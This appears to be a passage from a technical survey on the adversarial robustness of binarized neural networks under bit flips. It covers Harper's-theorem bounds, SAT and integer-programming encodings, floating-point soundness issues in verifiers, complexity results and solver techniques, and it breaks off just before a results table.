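Harper's theorem limits the average r(x), and for every k it also sets a minimum share of inputs with r(x) ≤ k. For a balanced function on 784 bits, at least 5.7% of inputs have r(x) = 1, at least about 52% have r(x) ≤ 10, and at least about 97% have r(x) ≤ 30.

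A network can reach maximum robustness without hidden layers. Räty notes that exact Hamming balls are the only optimal sets of their sizes. For odd n, the best balanced functions are therefore exactly those that compare an input with a fixed pattern and check whether more than half of the bits agree. A single binarized neuron with weights +1 and −1 does this. Keevash and Long (2018) prove in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* that a set whose boundary is nearly as small as possible must be close to a Hamming ball, so functions that are close to optimal probably look similar.

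The ceiling also helps in interpreting published results. Shi and colleagues trained two small networks with binary neurons to tell handwritten ones from twos in 256-bit images. The networks had the same structure and differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Their test accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%, but their model robustness, computed exactly from a decision diagram of each network, was 11.77 and 3.62. A balanced function on 256 bits cannot exceed about 6.9, and even a function that gives one label to 90% of all inputs can reach only about 11.5. The first network must therefore give the same label to more than 90% of all possible images, so some of its lead in robustness may come from this imbalance and not from a better rule for recognising digits.

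### How far away is the nearest mistake?

Diochnos and colleagues apply the same geometry to misclassified inputs. They assume that inputs are uniformly random bit strings, each with a correct label, and that the classifier is wrong on some fraction of them. Harper's theorem implies that the neighbourhoods of the set of misclassified inputs grow at least as fast as those of a ball of the same size.

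Suppose a classifier of 784-bit images is wrong on 1% of them. The number of ones in a random image averages 392 with a standard deviation of 14, so a ball around the all-zeros image that holds 1% of all images extends to about 359 ones. Adding every image within 33 flips of the ball extends it to 392 ones, which covers half of all images, and 66 flips cover 99%. Any other set of mistakes of the same size grows at least as much with the same number of flips. An adversary who may flip 33 bits can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to at least 50%, for any classifier and any task. For n-bit inputs with large n, the two distances are about 1.17√n and 2.34√n. They exceed the ceiling of 11.7 flips because reaching a set that contains 1% of the inputs takes more flips than reaching one that contains half.

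The theorem establishes that such flips exist, but not that anyone can find them. Diochnos and colleagues left open whether an efficient attack could achieve similar bounds. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that one can, up to a constant factor. A polynomial-time adversary can raise the error from 1% to 99% with a number of flips proportional to √n. This result holds for every product distribution, in which each bit is drawn independently but may have its own probability of being 1.

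### Are random bit strings a fair test?

The main objection to all these uniform measures is that most random bit strings are noise. A handwritten digit might cover 150 of 784 pixels with ink. The probability that a random image has 150 or fewer inked pixels is below 1 in 10^64.

Model robustness therefore depends very little on how a function labels the images that matter, and a function that recognises every digit can score practically the same as one that recognises none. If the best balanced function on 784 bits were given arbitrary labels on all images with at most 150 ink pixels, its model robustness would change by less than a billionth, because a typical random image has hundreds more ink pixels and is much closer to an existing label boundary than to any relabelled image.

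The theorems about mistakes also assume that every input has a correct label, but noise has none. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not cover images, voices or other data of practical interest. They defend the uniform distribution as a first step and note that many problems in learning theory use it directly.

One reply is to average r(x) under a distribution that makes realistic inputs more likely, instead of counting each input equally. This can reverse the ranking of two functions. If each of three bits is independently 1 with probability 0.9, the AND function's average falls from 1.625 to 1.03, because most of the probability now lies at or next to 111, while the majority neuron's rises from 1.25 to 1.73.

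The square-root limit still holds when each bit has its own probability. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) quotes a bound for independent bits: if a set has probability p, the inputs more than b flips away from it have a total probability of at most e^(−b²/n)/p. For a label with probability one half on 784 bits, at most 0.8% of the probability lies more than 66 flips from the nearest input with that label. Independent bits are also a poor model of images, since a stroke makes neighbouring pixels black together. A distribution that captures strokes would have to be learned from data, and the robustness result would depend on how good the learned distribution was.

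Another reply is to constrain the inputs. This works well for tables, where one can state exactly which codes are valid, and it can even remove the one-flip obstacle. Changing a one-hot category takes two flips, so a walk that flips one bit at a time has to pass through invalid codes. If x and x′ must both be valid, every classifier of one-hot data is robust with radius 1, but only vacuously, because no two valid codes differ by a single flip.

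Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen observe that they could in theory limit their property to meaningful inputs, but that images generally have no such formal description. They deliberately include noise because, like invalid codes, it can cause false alarms but never a false guarantee. If robustness is averaged over all inputs, however, including noise can make a network look more robust than it is on meaningful ones.

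The remaining reply is to average over a test set. For Shi and colleagues' two networks, the averages on test images were 4.47 and 2.61 flips, compared with 11.77 and 3.62 over all inputs. The ranking is the same, but the first network's advantage shrinks from a factor of 3.3 to 1.7. Two networks are too few to show whether uniform and test-set rankings usually agree. The test-set average is more relevant to how a classifier will behave on ordinary data, even though it is only an estimate. Uniform averages are better for comparing functions as mathematical objects, or for applications where any bit string may occur.

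### Why the ceiling does not bind on a test set

Harper's theorem limits an average over all inputs, and most of those inputs lie near the boundary between labels. A test set contains only a tiny fraction of all inputs, and the ones it contains may all lie far from the boundary. An extreme example is the majority function on 783 bits, with only the all-white and all-black images as the test set. Both images have r(x) = 392, while the average over all inputs is 11.67.

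The distance between test examples with different labels limits how robust a network can be on them. Suppose x and y differ in D bits and the network gives them different labels. If we flip those bits one at a time to get from x to y, and the label first changes at step i, then r(x) is at most i. The input just before that step still has the label of x and is D − i + 1 flips from y, so r(y) is at most D − i + 1. Adding the two bounds gives r(x) + r(y) ≤ D + 1. The majority neuron reaches this limit at 000 and 111, where D = 3 and both inputs have r = 2.

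If all test images of different classes are at least D flips apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest test image does nearly as well as this limit allows. To change the label of a test image x, an attacker must move at least as close to an image of another class as to x, which takes at least D/2 flips. With D = 60, every test image would have r(x) ≥ 30, well above 11.7. Such a classifier might generalise poorly to new images, so this proves only that the uniform ceiling does not rule out this much robustness on the test images.

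Several researchers have asked whether real data are subject to a similar geometric limit. The underlying effect, concentration of measure, means that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point is close to any set of substantial probability. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises such results for spheres, balls and cubes under uniform distributions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect from samples of real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that there is no cause to give up on finding more robust ones.

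*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, on several image benchmarks, the best robust training methods at the time fell far short of the limit implied by concentration. It also argues that this limit is unrealistic because the calculation ignores the labels. The calculation considers the worst possible set of mistakes of a given size anywhere in the input space, but a trained classifier may never make those mistakes.

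*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the geometric results for spheres probably do not explain adversarial examples in practice by themselves. It describes learning problems for which a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it, but no algorithm in the broad class that learns only from statistical averages of the data can find it efficiently.

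## How is a binarized network written as exact constraints?

Every neuron of a BNN can be written as a statement of the form "the output is 1 exactly when at least k of these conditions hold", where each condition concerns a single bit. To reach this form, Narodytska and colleagues start with a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program uses real-valued variables for each neuron's sum and normalized value. They then eliminate these variables, replace −1 and +1 with false and true, and convert the result into clauses.

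### Folding three steps into one threshold

A neuron outputs +1 when α(y − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0, where y is the signed sum of its inputs plus the constant b. Let s be the signed sum without b. If α is positive, rearranging gives

s ≥ μ − b − σγ/α.

A single threshold thus replaces five constants. In the earlier example (weights 1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2, γ = 0.1), the threshold is −0.1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1/0.12, or about −1.27. Since s is always a whole number, it is at least −1.27 exactly when it is at least −1, so we can round the threshold up to −1 without changing any output.

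If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when s is at most the threshold, which we round down. For example, changing the signs of both α and γ reverses the sign of z for every input. The threshold is still −1.27, but the condition is now s ≤ −2, which holds only for the input (−1, +1). Narodytska and colleagues also round down in this case, but they keep the "≥". As written, their condition for this example would be s ≥ −2, and the neuron would always output +1. Jia and Rinard state the reversed inequality correctly in an appendix. If α is zero, z equals γ and the output is constant.

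### From signed sums to counting

The next step replaces each input, which is −1 or +1, by 2x − 1, where x is 0 or 1. In the example, x1 − x2 ≥ −1 becomes 2x1 − 2x2 ≥ −1, or x1 − x2 ≥ −0.5. Since −x2 equals (not x2) − 1, this is the same as x1 + (not x2) ≥ 0.5. The left side is a whole number, so we can round again:

x1 + (not x2) ≥ 1.

The neuron outputs 1 when x1 is true or x2 is false. Its five real-valued constants have disappeared.

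The same method works for any number of inputs. A literal is a variable or its negation. We use the literal x for each weight of +1, "not x" for each weight of −1, and no literal for a weight of 0, so a literal is true when the input agrees with the sign of its weight. If p of the n literals are true, the signed sum s is 2p − n, so the condition s ≥ C becomes p ≥ (C + n)/2, rounded up. With C = −1 and n = 2, this gives p ≥ 1, as before.

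The result is a reified cardinality constraint,

y = [l1 + … + ln ≥ k],

where the l's are literals and k is a whole number. "Cardinality" refers to the counting of true literals. "Reified" means that the truth value of the condition is itself a variable, y, which the constraints for the next layer can use as an input. Yang and colleagues call the same thing a conditional cardinality constraint. Neurons with a negative scale also fit this form, because "at most k of n literals are true" means the same as "at least n − k of their negations are true".

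Applied to the parity network, the translation gives four constraints, each requiring at least two of three literals:

- h1 = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2]
- h2 = [x1 + (not x2) + (not x3) ≥ 2]
- h3 = [(not x1) + x2 + (not x3) ≥ 2]
- y = [h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 2]

### From counting to clauses

An ordinary SAT solver accepts only clauses. For a neuron with three inputs, we can write the clauses directly. The constraint y = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2] is equivalent to six clauses. Three of them, (not y or x1 or x2), (not y or x1 or x3) and (not y or x2 or x3), allow y to be true only if at least two inputs are. The others, (y or not x1 or not x2), (y or not x1 or not x3) and (y or not x2 or not x3), force y to be true whenever two inputs are. This method soon becomes impractical, because a neuron with 20 inputs and a threshold of k = 10 would need 352,716 clauses.

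Narodytska and colleagues avoid this growth with a sequential counter, which adds variables for the running totals. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. The following rules define it:

- r(1, 1) = l1, and r(1, j) is false for every j above 1.
- r(i, 1) = li or r(i − 1, 1).
- r(i, j) = (li and r(i − 1, j − 1)) or r(i − 1, j), for j above 1.

By the last rule, there are at least j true literals among the first i in two cases. Either there were already j before the i-th, or there were j − 1 and the i-th is true as well. The neuron's output is the final entry, y = r(n, k). For the majority neuron and the input 101, the counter takes these values:

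| Inputs read | Latest bit | At least 1 | At least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry takes at most four clauses. For example, r(3, 2) = (x3 and r(2, 1)) or r(2, 2) becomes

- (not r(3, 2) or x3 or r(2, 2))
- (not r(3, 2) or r(2, 1) or r(2, 2))
- (r(3, 2) or not x3 or not r(2, 1))
- (r(3, 2) or not r(2, 2))

The neuron with 20 inputs and k = 10 now needs 200 extra variables and 754 clauses.

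### Comparing the labels' scores

To find the network's label, the formula has to compare the scores in the last layer. Take two labels, i and j. An input with the same weight in both scores contributes equally to each and cancels out. Suppose the weights differ on m inputs, and q of those inputs agree with label i's weights. The two signed sums then differ by 2(2q − m). With constants bi and bj, label i scores at least as high as label j when

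q ≥ m/2 + (bj − bi)/4,

rounded up. This is another reified cardinality constraint. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, the weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the constants are −0.5 and 0.2. Here m = 2, and q must be at least 1.175 and therefore 2. The first label wins only if x1 is true and x2 is false.

The derivation requires both scores to have the same scale. Jia and Rinard apply batch normalization to the last layer too, but with one scale for all labels. With separate scales, some inputs would count for more than others in the comparison, and counting literals would not be enough. Sharing the scale did not visibly hurt a small CIFAR-10 network, which reached 55.22% test accuracy with a shared scale, 54.74% with separate scales, and 52.04% without batch normalization in the last layer. Each figure comes from a single training run.

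The constraints need care when labels have tied scores. Narodytska and colleagues assume that no two scores are equal. If two labels tied for the highest score, the constraints would require the network to return both at once. No assignment can satisfy that, so the formula would exclude the input and the verifier could miss an adversarial one. Jia and Rinard instead treat an input as adversarial only if another label scores strictly higher than the original, which is correct if the running program resolves ties in favour of the original label. Many programs return whichever tied label comes first in the list. In those programs, an earlier label can replace the original with an equal score, but a later label needs a higher score.

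### The robustness query

To ask whether a network is robust at an input x with radius k, we look for an altered input x′ that satisfies three conditions at once:

1. x′ is within k bit flips of x.
2. The bits of the hidden neurons and the label are those the network computes for x′.
3. The label of x′ differs from the label of x.

The first condition, which describes the Hamming ball, is a cardinality constraint. Since x is fixed, a single literal represents a flip of bit i. This literal is "not x′i" if the original bit is 1, and x′i if it is 0. At most k of these literals may be true. The constraint must always hold, so it is not reified. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels and k = 3, a sequential counter needs 784 × 4 = 3,136 extra variables, plus a clause that forbids a total of four flips.

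The second condition consists of the neurons' constraints. The third takes one clause if the network has a single output bit. With ten labels, it takes nine comparisons with the original label and a clause that requires at least one of the other labels to win its comparison. Narodytska and colleagues point out that the formula does not have to rank all ten labels. Using the true label of x, as they do, changes only the third condition.

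Because the reified constraints and the counter rules are equivalences, fixing the bits of x′ fixes every other variable to the value the network computes. The formula's solutions therefore correspond one-to-one with the adversarial inputs in the ball. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the ball contains no adversarial input, and the network is robust at x. If the solver finds a solution, x′ can be read from it and checked by running the network.

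Encoding only half of an equivalence would break this one-to-one correspondence. If a formula required y to be true when at least k literals are true, but allowed either value otherwise, the solver could set y to true when the neuron should be off. It could then report an input as adversarial even though the network labels it correctly. The correspondence also helps in counting adversarial inputs.

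### Two complete queries

The table gives the full queries for the majority neuron and the parity network at 000 with one flip allowed. The variables x1, x2 and x3 stand for the altered input. The original labels are 0 for the majority neuron and 1 for the parity network.

| Condition | Majority neuron | Parity network |
|---|---|---|
| At most one flip | x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 |
| Network | y = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2] | the four constraints for h1, h2, h3 and y given above |
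| Different label | y | not y |

For the majority neuron, the ball gives the clauses (not x1 or not x2), (not x1 or not x3) and (not x2 or not x3). The neuron adds the six clauses listed earlier, and the third condition adds the clause (y). Since y must be true, three of the neuron's clauses reduce to (x1 or x2), (x1 or x3) and (x2 or x3). With the ball's clauses, these form the same six clauses as the earlier query at 111, which had no solution. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the majority neuron is robust at 000 with radius 1.

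For the parity network, the formula has seven variables and 28 clauses: three for the ball, six for each of the four neurons, and "not y". One solution is x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1. Each hidden neuron then has only one true literal out of three, so h1, h2 and h3 are all 0 and y is 0. The input 001 is therefore adversarial. The formula's two other solutions give the inputs 010 and 100.

### How large the formulas become

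The encodings differ greatly in size. The table compares them for one neuron with n inputs and threshold k. Here, O(nk) means "at most proportional to nk when the numbers are large". The sizes of the counters and cardinality networks are those Jia and Rinard cite.

| Encoding | Extra variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses without extra variables | none | n!/(k!(n − k)!) + n!/((k − 1)!(n − k + 1)!) clauses |
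| Sequential counter | O(nk) | O(nk) clauses |
| Cardinality network | O(n log² k) | O(n log² k) clauses |
| Pseudo-Boolean or integer program | none | 2 inequalities |
| Native reified constraint | none | 1 |

A neuron with 784 input pixels and a threshold of 392 needs about 307,000 counter variables and 1.2 million clauses. A layer of 100 such neurons needs about 31 million variables. Yang and colleagues warn that networks with only a few hundred neurons can produce millions of variables and clauses. They give the size per neuron as O(n) for n inputs, but a sequential counter achieves this only if the threshold stays small as n grows.

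Cardinality networks, which sort the literals using a fixed pattern of comparisons, grow more slowly with the threshold, but this advantage disappears when the threshold is small. At k = 8, log² k (base 2) is 9, so the two formulas give similar sizes apart from constant factors. Jia and Rinard train their networks to have low thresholds and note that asymptotic formulas are then a poor guide.

Pseudo-Boolean constraints are linear inequalities over bits with whole-number coefficients. Two of them describe a neuron completely:

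- l1 + … + ln ≥ k·y
- l1 + … + ln ≤ k − 1 + (n − k + 1)·y

If y = 1, the first inequality requires at least k true literals and the second allows any number up to n. If y = 0, the first has no effect and the second allows at most k − 1. For the majority neuron, the two inequalities are x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2y and x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 + 2y.

Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, use an equivalent pair of inequalities for each neuron. Their program maximizes an alternative label's score minus the original label's score, rather than only checking whether another label can win. The input is robust if the maximum is zero or less, and the solver can stop as soon as the sign is determined. Earlier integer programs had to be solved once for every alternative label, but Kim and Luedtke add variables that select the label, so one program covers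 them all. The distance is also easy to change, because L1 and L∞ bounds are linear constraints and a Euclidean bound is quadratic.

The weakness of this encoding is its linear relaxation, in which bits may take fractional values between 0 and 1. Integer-programming solvers solve this easier problem to obtain bounds. With one true input, the two inequalities for the majority neuron allow any y from 0 to 0.5, although the real output is 0. A neuron with a threshold of 392 and 391 true inputs should also output 0, but the relaxation allows y to reach 391/392. These errors can build up from layer to layer, so the relaxed problem may allow another label to win when the real network does not. The solver must then split the problem into many cases to rule out that label.

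A native constraint avoids both the extra variables and the relaxation, but it requires a solver built to handle it. In the input format of Yang and colleagues, each neuron is written as one line of text that lists its literals, threshold and output variable.

### Encoding the network as a circuit

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, independently developed an encoding based on methods for checking computer chips. They describe each neuron as a circuit that compares the inputs with the weights using XNOR gates, counts the agreements and checks whether they make up at least half of the total. The neuron's constant, which is −1 or +1, counts as the weight of an extra input that is always +1. In their example, three of five values agree, which meets the threshold of 3 (half of five, rounded up), so the neuron outputs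 1.

They then connect the network's inputs and outputs to a second circuit that outputs 1 if some undesired property holds. The combined circuit, called a miter, has a single output bit, which should always be 0. Standard chip-design software converts the miter into clauses, and a SAT solver searches for an input that makes the output 1. For robustness, the undesired property would be "the input is in the ball and the label differs", so this is the same question as before.

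The main addition is sharing work between neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on four inputs, the circuit can count the agreements on those inputs once and use the result for both. When a group of neurons has identical weights on several inputs, the saving is the number of those inputs times one less than the number of neurons. Finding the group with the largest saving is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would solve every NP-complete problem quickly, so Cheng and colleagues use a fast search that may miss it. Sharing removes repetition between neurons, while sequential counters make individual neurons smaller, and Cheng and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

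Compact formulas can still be hard to solve. Cheng and colleagues prove that verifying BNNs is NP-complete when the property can be any relation between inputs and outputs. They translate 3-SAT into a single-layer network with one neuron per clause. With inputs of −1 and +1, the clause (x3 or not x5 or x6) becomes a neuron with the sum −x3 + x5 − x6 − x7 − 1, where x7 is fixed at +1. The sum is 1 if the clause is false and at most −1 otherwise, so the formula has a solution exactly when all neurons can output −1 at once.

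### What exactness buys

Proofs about ordinary networks usually ignore floating-point rounding, whose effects depend on the precision of the numbers and the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 before adding 1 gives 1 in both. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different scores on the same input.

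Attackers can exploit such differences. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) targeted an exact verifier for ordinary networks. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it as robust, and took the input in its neighbourhood that came closest to changing the label. They then added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1) until rounding errors changed the network's label. Different implementations of the same network make different rounding errors, so they had to repeat the search for each. They name quantized networks, which compute with a small set of values, as one solution. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested missed this.

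For networks that nobody has tampered with, the practical danger appears small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined the certifier by Tobler and colleagues described earlier, which calculates in exact fractions. For three normally trained image classifiers, it found false certificates at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use in practice, a search found none for any test image. But when Murray added a million to the constants of the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it out in the output layer, rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, while accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates,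 or 7.9%, were false.

A BNN's sums don't have this problem because each intermediate total is a whole number no larger than the number of inputs, and single precision represents all whole numbers up to 2^24 exactly. A neuron with fewer than about 16.7 million inputs therefore gets the same sum in any order, even in floating-point arithmetic.

Sound proofs for real-valued networks are also possible, but they take extra work. Murray bounds the rounding error separately and certifies an image only if its lead is large enough to also absorb that error. This stricter test removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10. The method is incomplete, so it can fail to certify a robust image. Another option is to analyse the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight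 general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% and wrong answers for 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

### Where exactness stops

The formula describes the folded network, which has whole-number thresholds. A program that still computes batch normalization in floating point can give different outputs. Suppose α = σ = 1, b = −0.1, μ = −0.3 and γ = −0.2, and the signed sum is 0. Then z is exactly 0 and the neuron should output +1. In double precision, −0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 gives about −3 × 10^−17, and the neuron outputs −1. The simplest fix is to run the folded network. Alternatively, a neuron with n inputs has only n + 1 possible signed sums, so one can find the threshold the program actually uses by running the normalization step on each of them.

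The first layer is harder to encode because its inputs are often not bits. If pixels with 256 grey levels enter in binary notation, their digits carry different weights, so the neuron no longer just counts literals. With a thermometer code it counts literals again, but at 255 bits per pixel, a neuron that reads 784 pixels would have 199,920 of them. In an integer program, Kim and Luedtke can represent each pixel with one integer variable if pixel values are multiples of a fixed fraction 1/q. Real-valued weights in the first layer would cause a more basic problem, because the neuron's sums would not be whole numbers. Rounding the threshold could then change the output, and the order of additions could matter again.

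Most BNN verifiers therefore reduce the inputs to a few levels first. Cheng and colleagues turned MNIST pixels into single bits and used three bits for each value in traffic sign images. Jia and Rinard chose a step between levels slightly larger than twice the largest change they allowed. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.3, the step was 0.61, so each pixel had only three levels and an allowed change could move it by at most one level.

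The proof covers the original image only if the verifier and the running program round pixels the same way. A value almost exactly halfway between two levels could round up in one and down in the other, which would reintroduce floating-point errors at the input. For images stored with 256 grey levels, a table of the rounded level for each value removes the ambiguity. Real-valued inputs, such as sensor readings, have too many possible values for such a short table, so their rounding step needs its own proof.

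## How do solvers decide robustness around one input, and can their answers be trusted?

Deciding whether a Hamming ball contains an adversarial input is hard in the worst case, but solvers decide many cases in well under a second. Their speed depends on the network, the changes allowed to the input, and how directly the solver can handle counting.

### Hard in the worst case

Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether r(x) is at least k is coNP-complete for Boolean functions written as formulas. When the answer to a problem in coNP is "no", there is short evidence for it that is easy to check. Here the evidence is an input with a different label, fewer than k flips away from x. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in coNP, and for SAT as well.

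Their proof starts from a formula f with n variables, made of "and" terms joined by "or". Deciding whether such a formula is true for every assignment is a standard coNP-complete problem. They add a new variable z to form g = (f or z). If f is always true, g is constant and r(x) is infinite. They state that, for every input x, f is always true exactly when r(x) is at least n + 1.

The proof needs a small correction because it can fail when the starting input has z = 1. For example, let f be (x1 or not x2), which is false only at 01, and start from 10 with z = 1. The only input that makes g false is 01 with z = 0, which is three flips away, so r(x) = n + 1 even though f is not always true. Starting with z = 0 fixes the proof, because g then changes its label within n flips whenever f is false somewhere.

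The result also holds for BNNs that allow weights of 0. Each hidden neuron can compute one "and" term by outputting true exactly when all of the term's literals are true, and the output neuron can compute the "or" by outputting true exactly when at least one of its inputs is true. So a single hidden layer is enough to make the question coNP-complete.

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) first proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes a BNN output +1. Like the earlier proof by Cheng and colleagues, this one turns each clause of a SAT formula into a neuron, which here outputs +1 if the clause is true and −1 if it is false. A final neuron sums the outputs of the m clauses and subtracts m − 1, which gives 1 if every clause is true and at most −1 otherwise. The problem is therefore hard even for networks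 with a single output bit.

Their second theorem concerns occlusion, in which a rectangle of fixed size hides part of an image and each pixel inside it may take any value. Deciding whether some occlusion changes the label is NP-complete. In the proof, the rectangle covers the entire image and the first layer converts each pixel to a bit, so the result follows from the first theorem. (The evidence given in the proof for a changed label is a vector of −1s and +1s. It should be the rectangle's position and pixel values, but this is easy to fix.) The theorem does not show that small rectangles are hard. A 3 by 3 rectangle has 676 positions in a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels and 512 possible fillings at each, so a program can try all 346,112 combinations.

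### Cases with fast methods

These proofs rely on networks built to encode difficult formulas and on changes that can affect the whole input. Restricting either the networks or the changes can make the question easy.

For a single neuron, we can find r(x) by counting true literals. Suppose the neuron's threshold is t and p of its literals are true. If p is at least t, the neuron outputs 1, and an attacker must make p − t + 1 literals false to switch it off. For the majority neuron at 111, this is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 flips. If p is below t, the attacker needs t − p flips to switch it on.

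For a network of any depth, robustness can also be decided in polynomial time when the radius k is fixed, by running the network on every input in the ball. The number of these inputs grows at most like n^k, so the method is of little practical use beyond very small radii.

The third theorem of Goyal and Dutta covers a more useful case, in which all pixels in the hidden rectangle must have the same colour c. A polynomial-time method can then check every position and every real-valued c. For a given position, the sum in each first-layer neuron has the form m·c + q, where m and q are constants, so the neuron switches at most once as c increases, at c = −q/m. Later layers receive only bits, so they too can change only at these switching points. In their example, two first-layer neurons have the sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3. They switch at c = −1 and c = −1.5, so the network has at most three behaviours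 to test.

The published algorithm can miss some intervals because it tests only the switching points and one value below the smallest. This works if every m is positive, but a neuron with the sum 5 − c outputs +1 up to c = 5 and −1 above it. The algorithm would test 5 and 4.9, get +1 both times and never try a larger value. Testing a value inside every interval as well as the switching points fixes this, so the theorem stands. The published formula also overestimates the running time. It multiplies the widths of all layers, which would grow exponentially with depth, but a run of the network takes only about one operation per weight.

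With 200 first-layer neurons and a 5 by 5 window on a 28 by 28 image, the corrected method needs at most 576 × 401, or about 231,000, runs. If pixels have 256 grey levels, trying every level at each of the 576 window positions takes 147,456 runs, so the theorem is useful mainly for real-valued pixels.

No such guarantee is known for Hamming balls of growing radius around inputs to general BNNs. In that setting, a claim that verification is tractable means only that a solver finished within some time limit on the networks tested.

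### How a solver reasons about a neuron

Researchers call a SAT solver's cycle of guessing, deducing and learning "conflict-driven clause learning", and its deduction step "propagation". Jia and Rinard point out that this procedure can also handle constraints that aren't clauses. The solver only has to be able to infer values from a constraint and explain each inference. They used this to extend the solver MiniSat into MiniSatCS, which handles reified cardinality constraints directly. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues extended a newer solver, CryptoMiniSat, in the same way to build CryptoMiniSat-BNN.

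For each neuron y = [l1 + … + ln ≥ k], CryptoMiniSat-BNN keeps two counters: T, the number of literals that are already true, and U, the number that have no value yet. The final count of true literals will be between T and T + U, which gives four rules:

| Situation | Inference |
|---|---|
| T ≥ k | y is true |
| T + U < k | y is false |
| y is true and T + U = k | all remaining literals are true |
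| y is false and T = k − 1 | all remaining literals are false |

If an inference contradicts a value the solver has already assigned, it has found a conflict.

For example, if the majority neuron y = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2] is false and x1 is true, then T = 1, U = 2 and k = 2. The last rule applies because one more true input would switch the neuron on, so x2 and x3 must both be false. The solver can explain these two inferences with the clauses (y or not x1 or not x2) and (y or not x1 or not x3).

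The solver uses these explanations to learn new clauses. In the earlier example, it checks whether one flip can change the neuron's label at 111. The ball requires at least two inputs to be true, and the new label requires y to be false. The solver guesses that x1 is true and infers that x2 and x3 are false, which violates the ball. The ball's explanation for the conflict is (x2 or x3). Two clauses that contain opposite literals, such as x2 and "not x2", together imply a clause made of all their other literals. Combining (x2 or x3) with the neuron's two explanations in this way gives (y or not x1). Since y is false, x1 must be false. The ball now forces x2 and x3 to be true, so the neuron's first rule makes y true, which contradicts the requested label. No guess is left to undo, so the neuron is robust at 111 with radius 1.

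The solver updates two numbers when a variable changes and writes out only the clauses it needs to analyse a conflict, never all the clauses that a neuron's constraint implies.

The two solvers differ in how long these clauses are. If a neuron has a threshold of 392 and y is false, but 500 literals are true, MiniSatCS lists all 500 in its explanation of the conflict. CryptoMiniSat-BNN lists only 392, which are enough to cause the conflict, and the shorter clause rules out more assignments.

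A solver that decides robustness at a given radius k can also compute r(x) exactly. Shi and colleagues suggest either raising k step by step until an adversarial input appears or using binary search. For a 784-bit input, binary search needs about ten queries, but the first would allow 392 flips. If r(x) is 3, raising k from 1 takes three queries, and none allows more than three flips.

### From hundreds of seconds to milliseconds

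The main experiments with these solvers allow different kinds of changes, and only one of them uses the Hamming distance:

| Work | Main solvers | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Narodytska and colleagues | Glucose (SAT), SCIP (integer programming) | L∞ |
| Jia and Rinard | MiniSatCS | L∞ |
| Kim and Luedtke | Gurobi (integer programming) | mostly L1, some L∞ and Euclidean |
| Yang and colleagues | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | Hamming |

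Narodytska and colleagues tested networks with 500 neurons in four hidden layers on three sets of handwritten digits: MNIST, a version with rotated digits, and a version with photographs as backgrounds. They drew 200 correctly classified images from each set, 20 per digit, and gave each method 300 seconds per image. The SAT formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

Besides SAT and integer programming, they tried a counterexample-guided search, which splits the formula into one part for the allowed changes and the first block of neurons, and another for the rest of the network. The solver first finds hidden bits that the first block can produce, then checks whether the rest of the network would give them a wrong label. If not, it identifies a subset of those bits that is enough to rule out a wrong label, and forbids that combination.

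In the parity network, for example, the input 101 has label 1 and hidden bits h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0. Suppose the solver searches for an adversarial input within one flip of 101 and tries 101 itself first. Because h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 make the output 1 whatever h3 is, the solver adds the clause (not h1 or not h2), which excludes every input that switches on both neurons. If it next tries 001, the hidden bits are all 0 and the output is 0, so 001 is adversarial.

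The table gives the number of images, out of 200, for which each method either found an adversarial input or proved that none exists:

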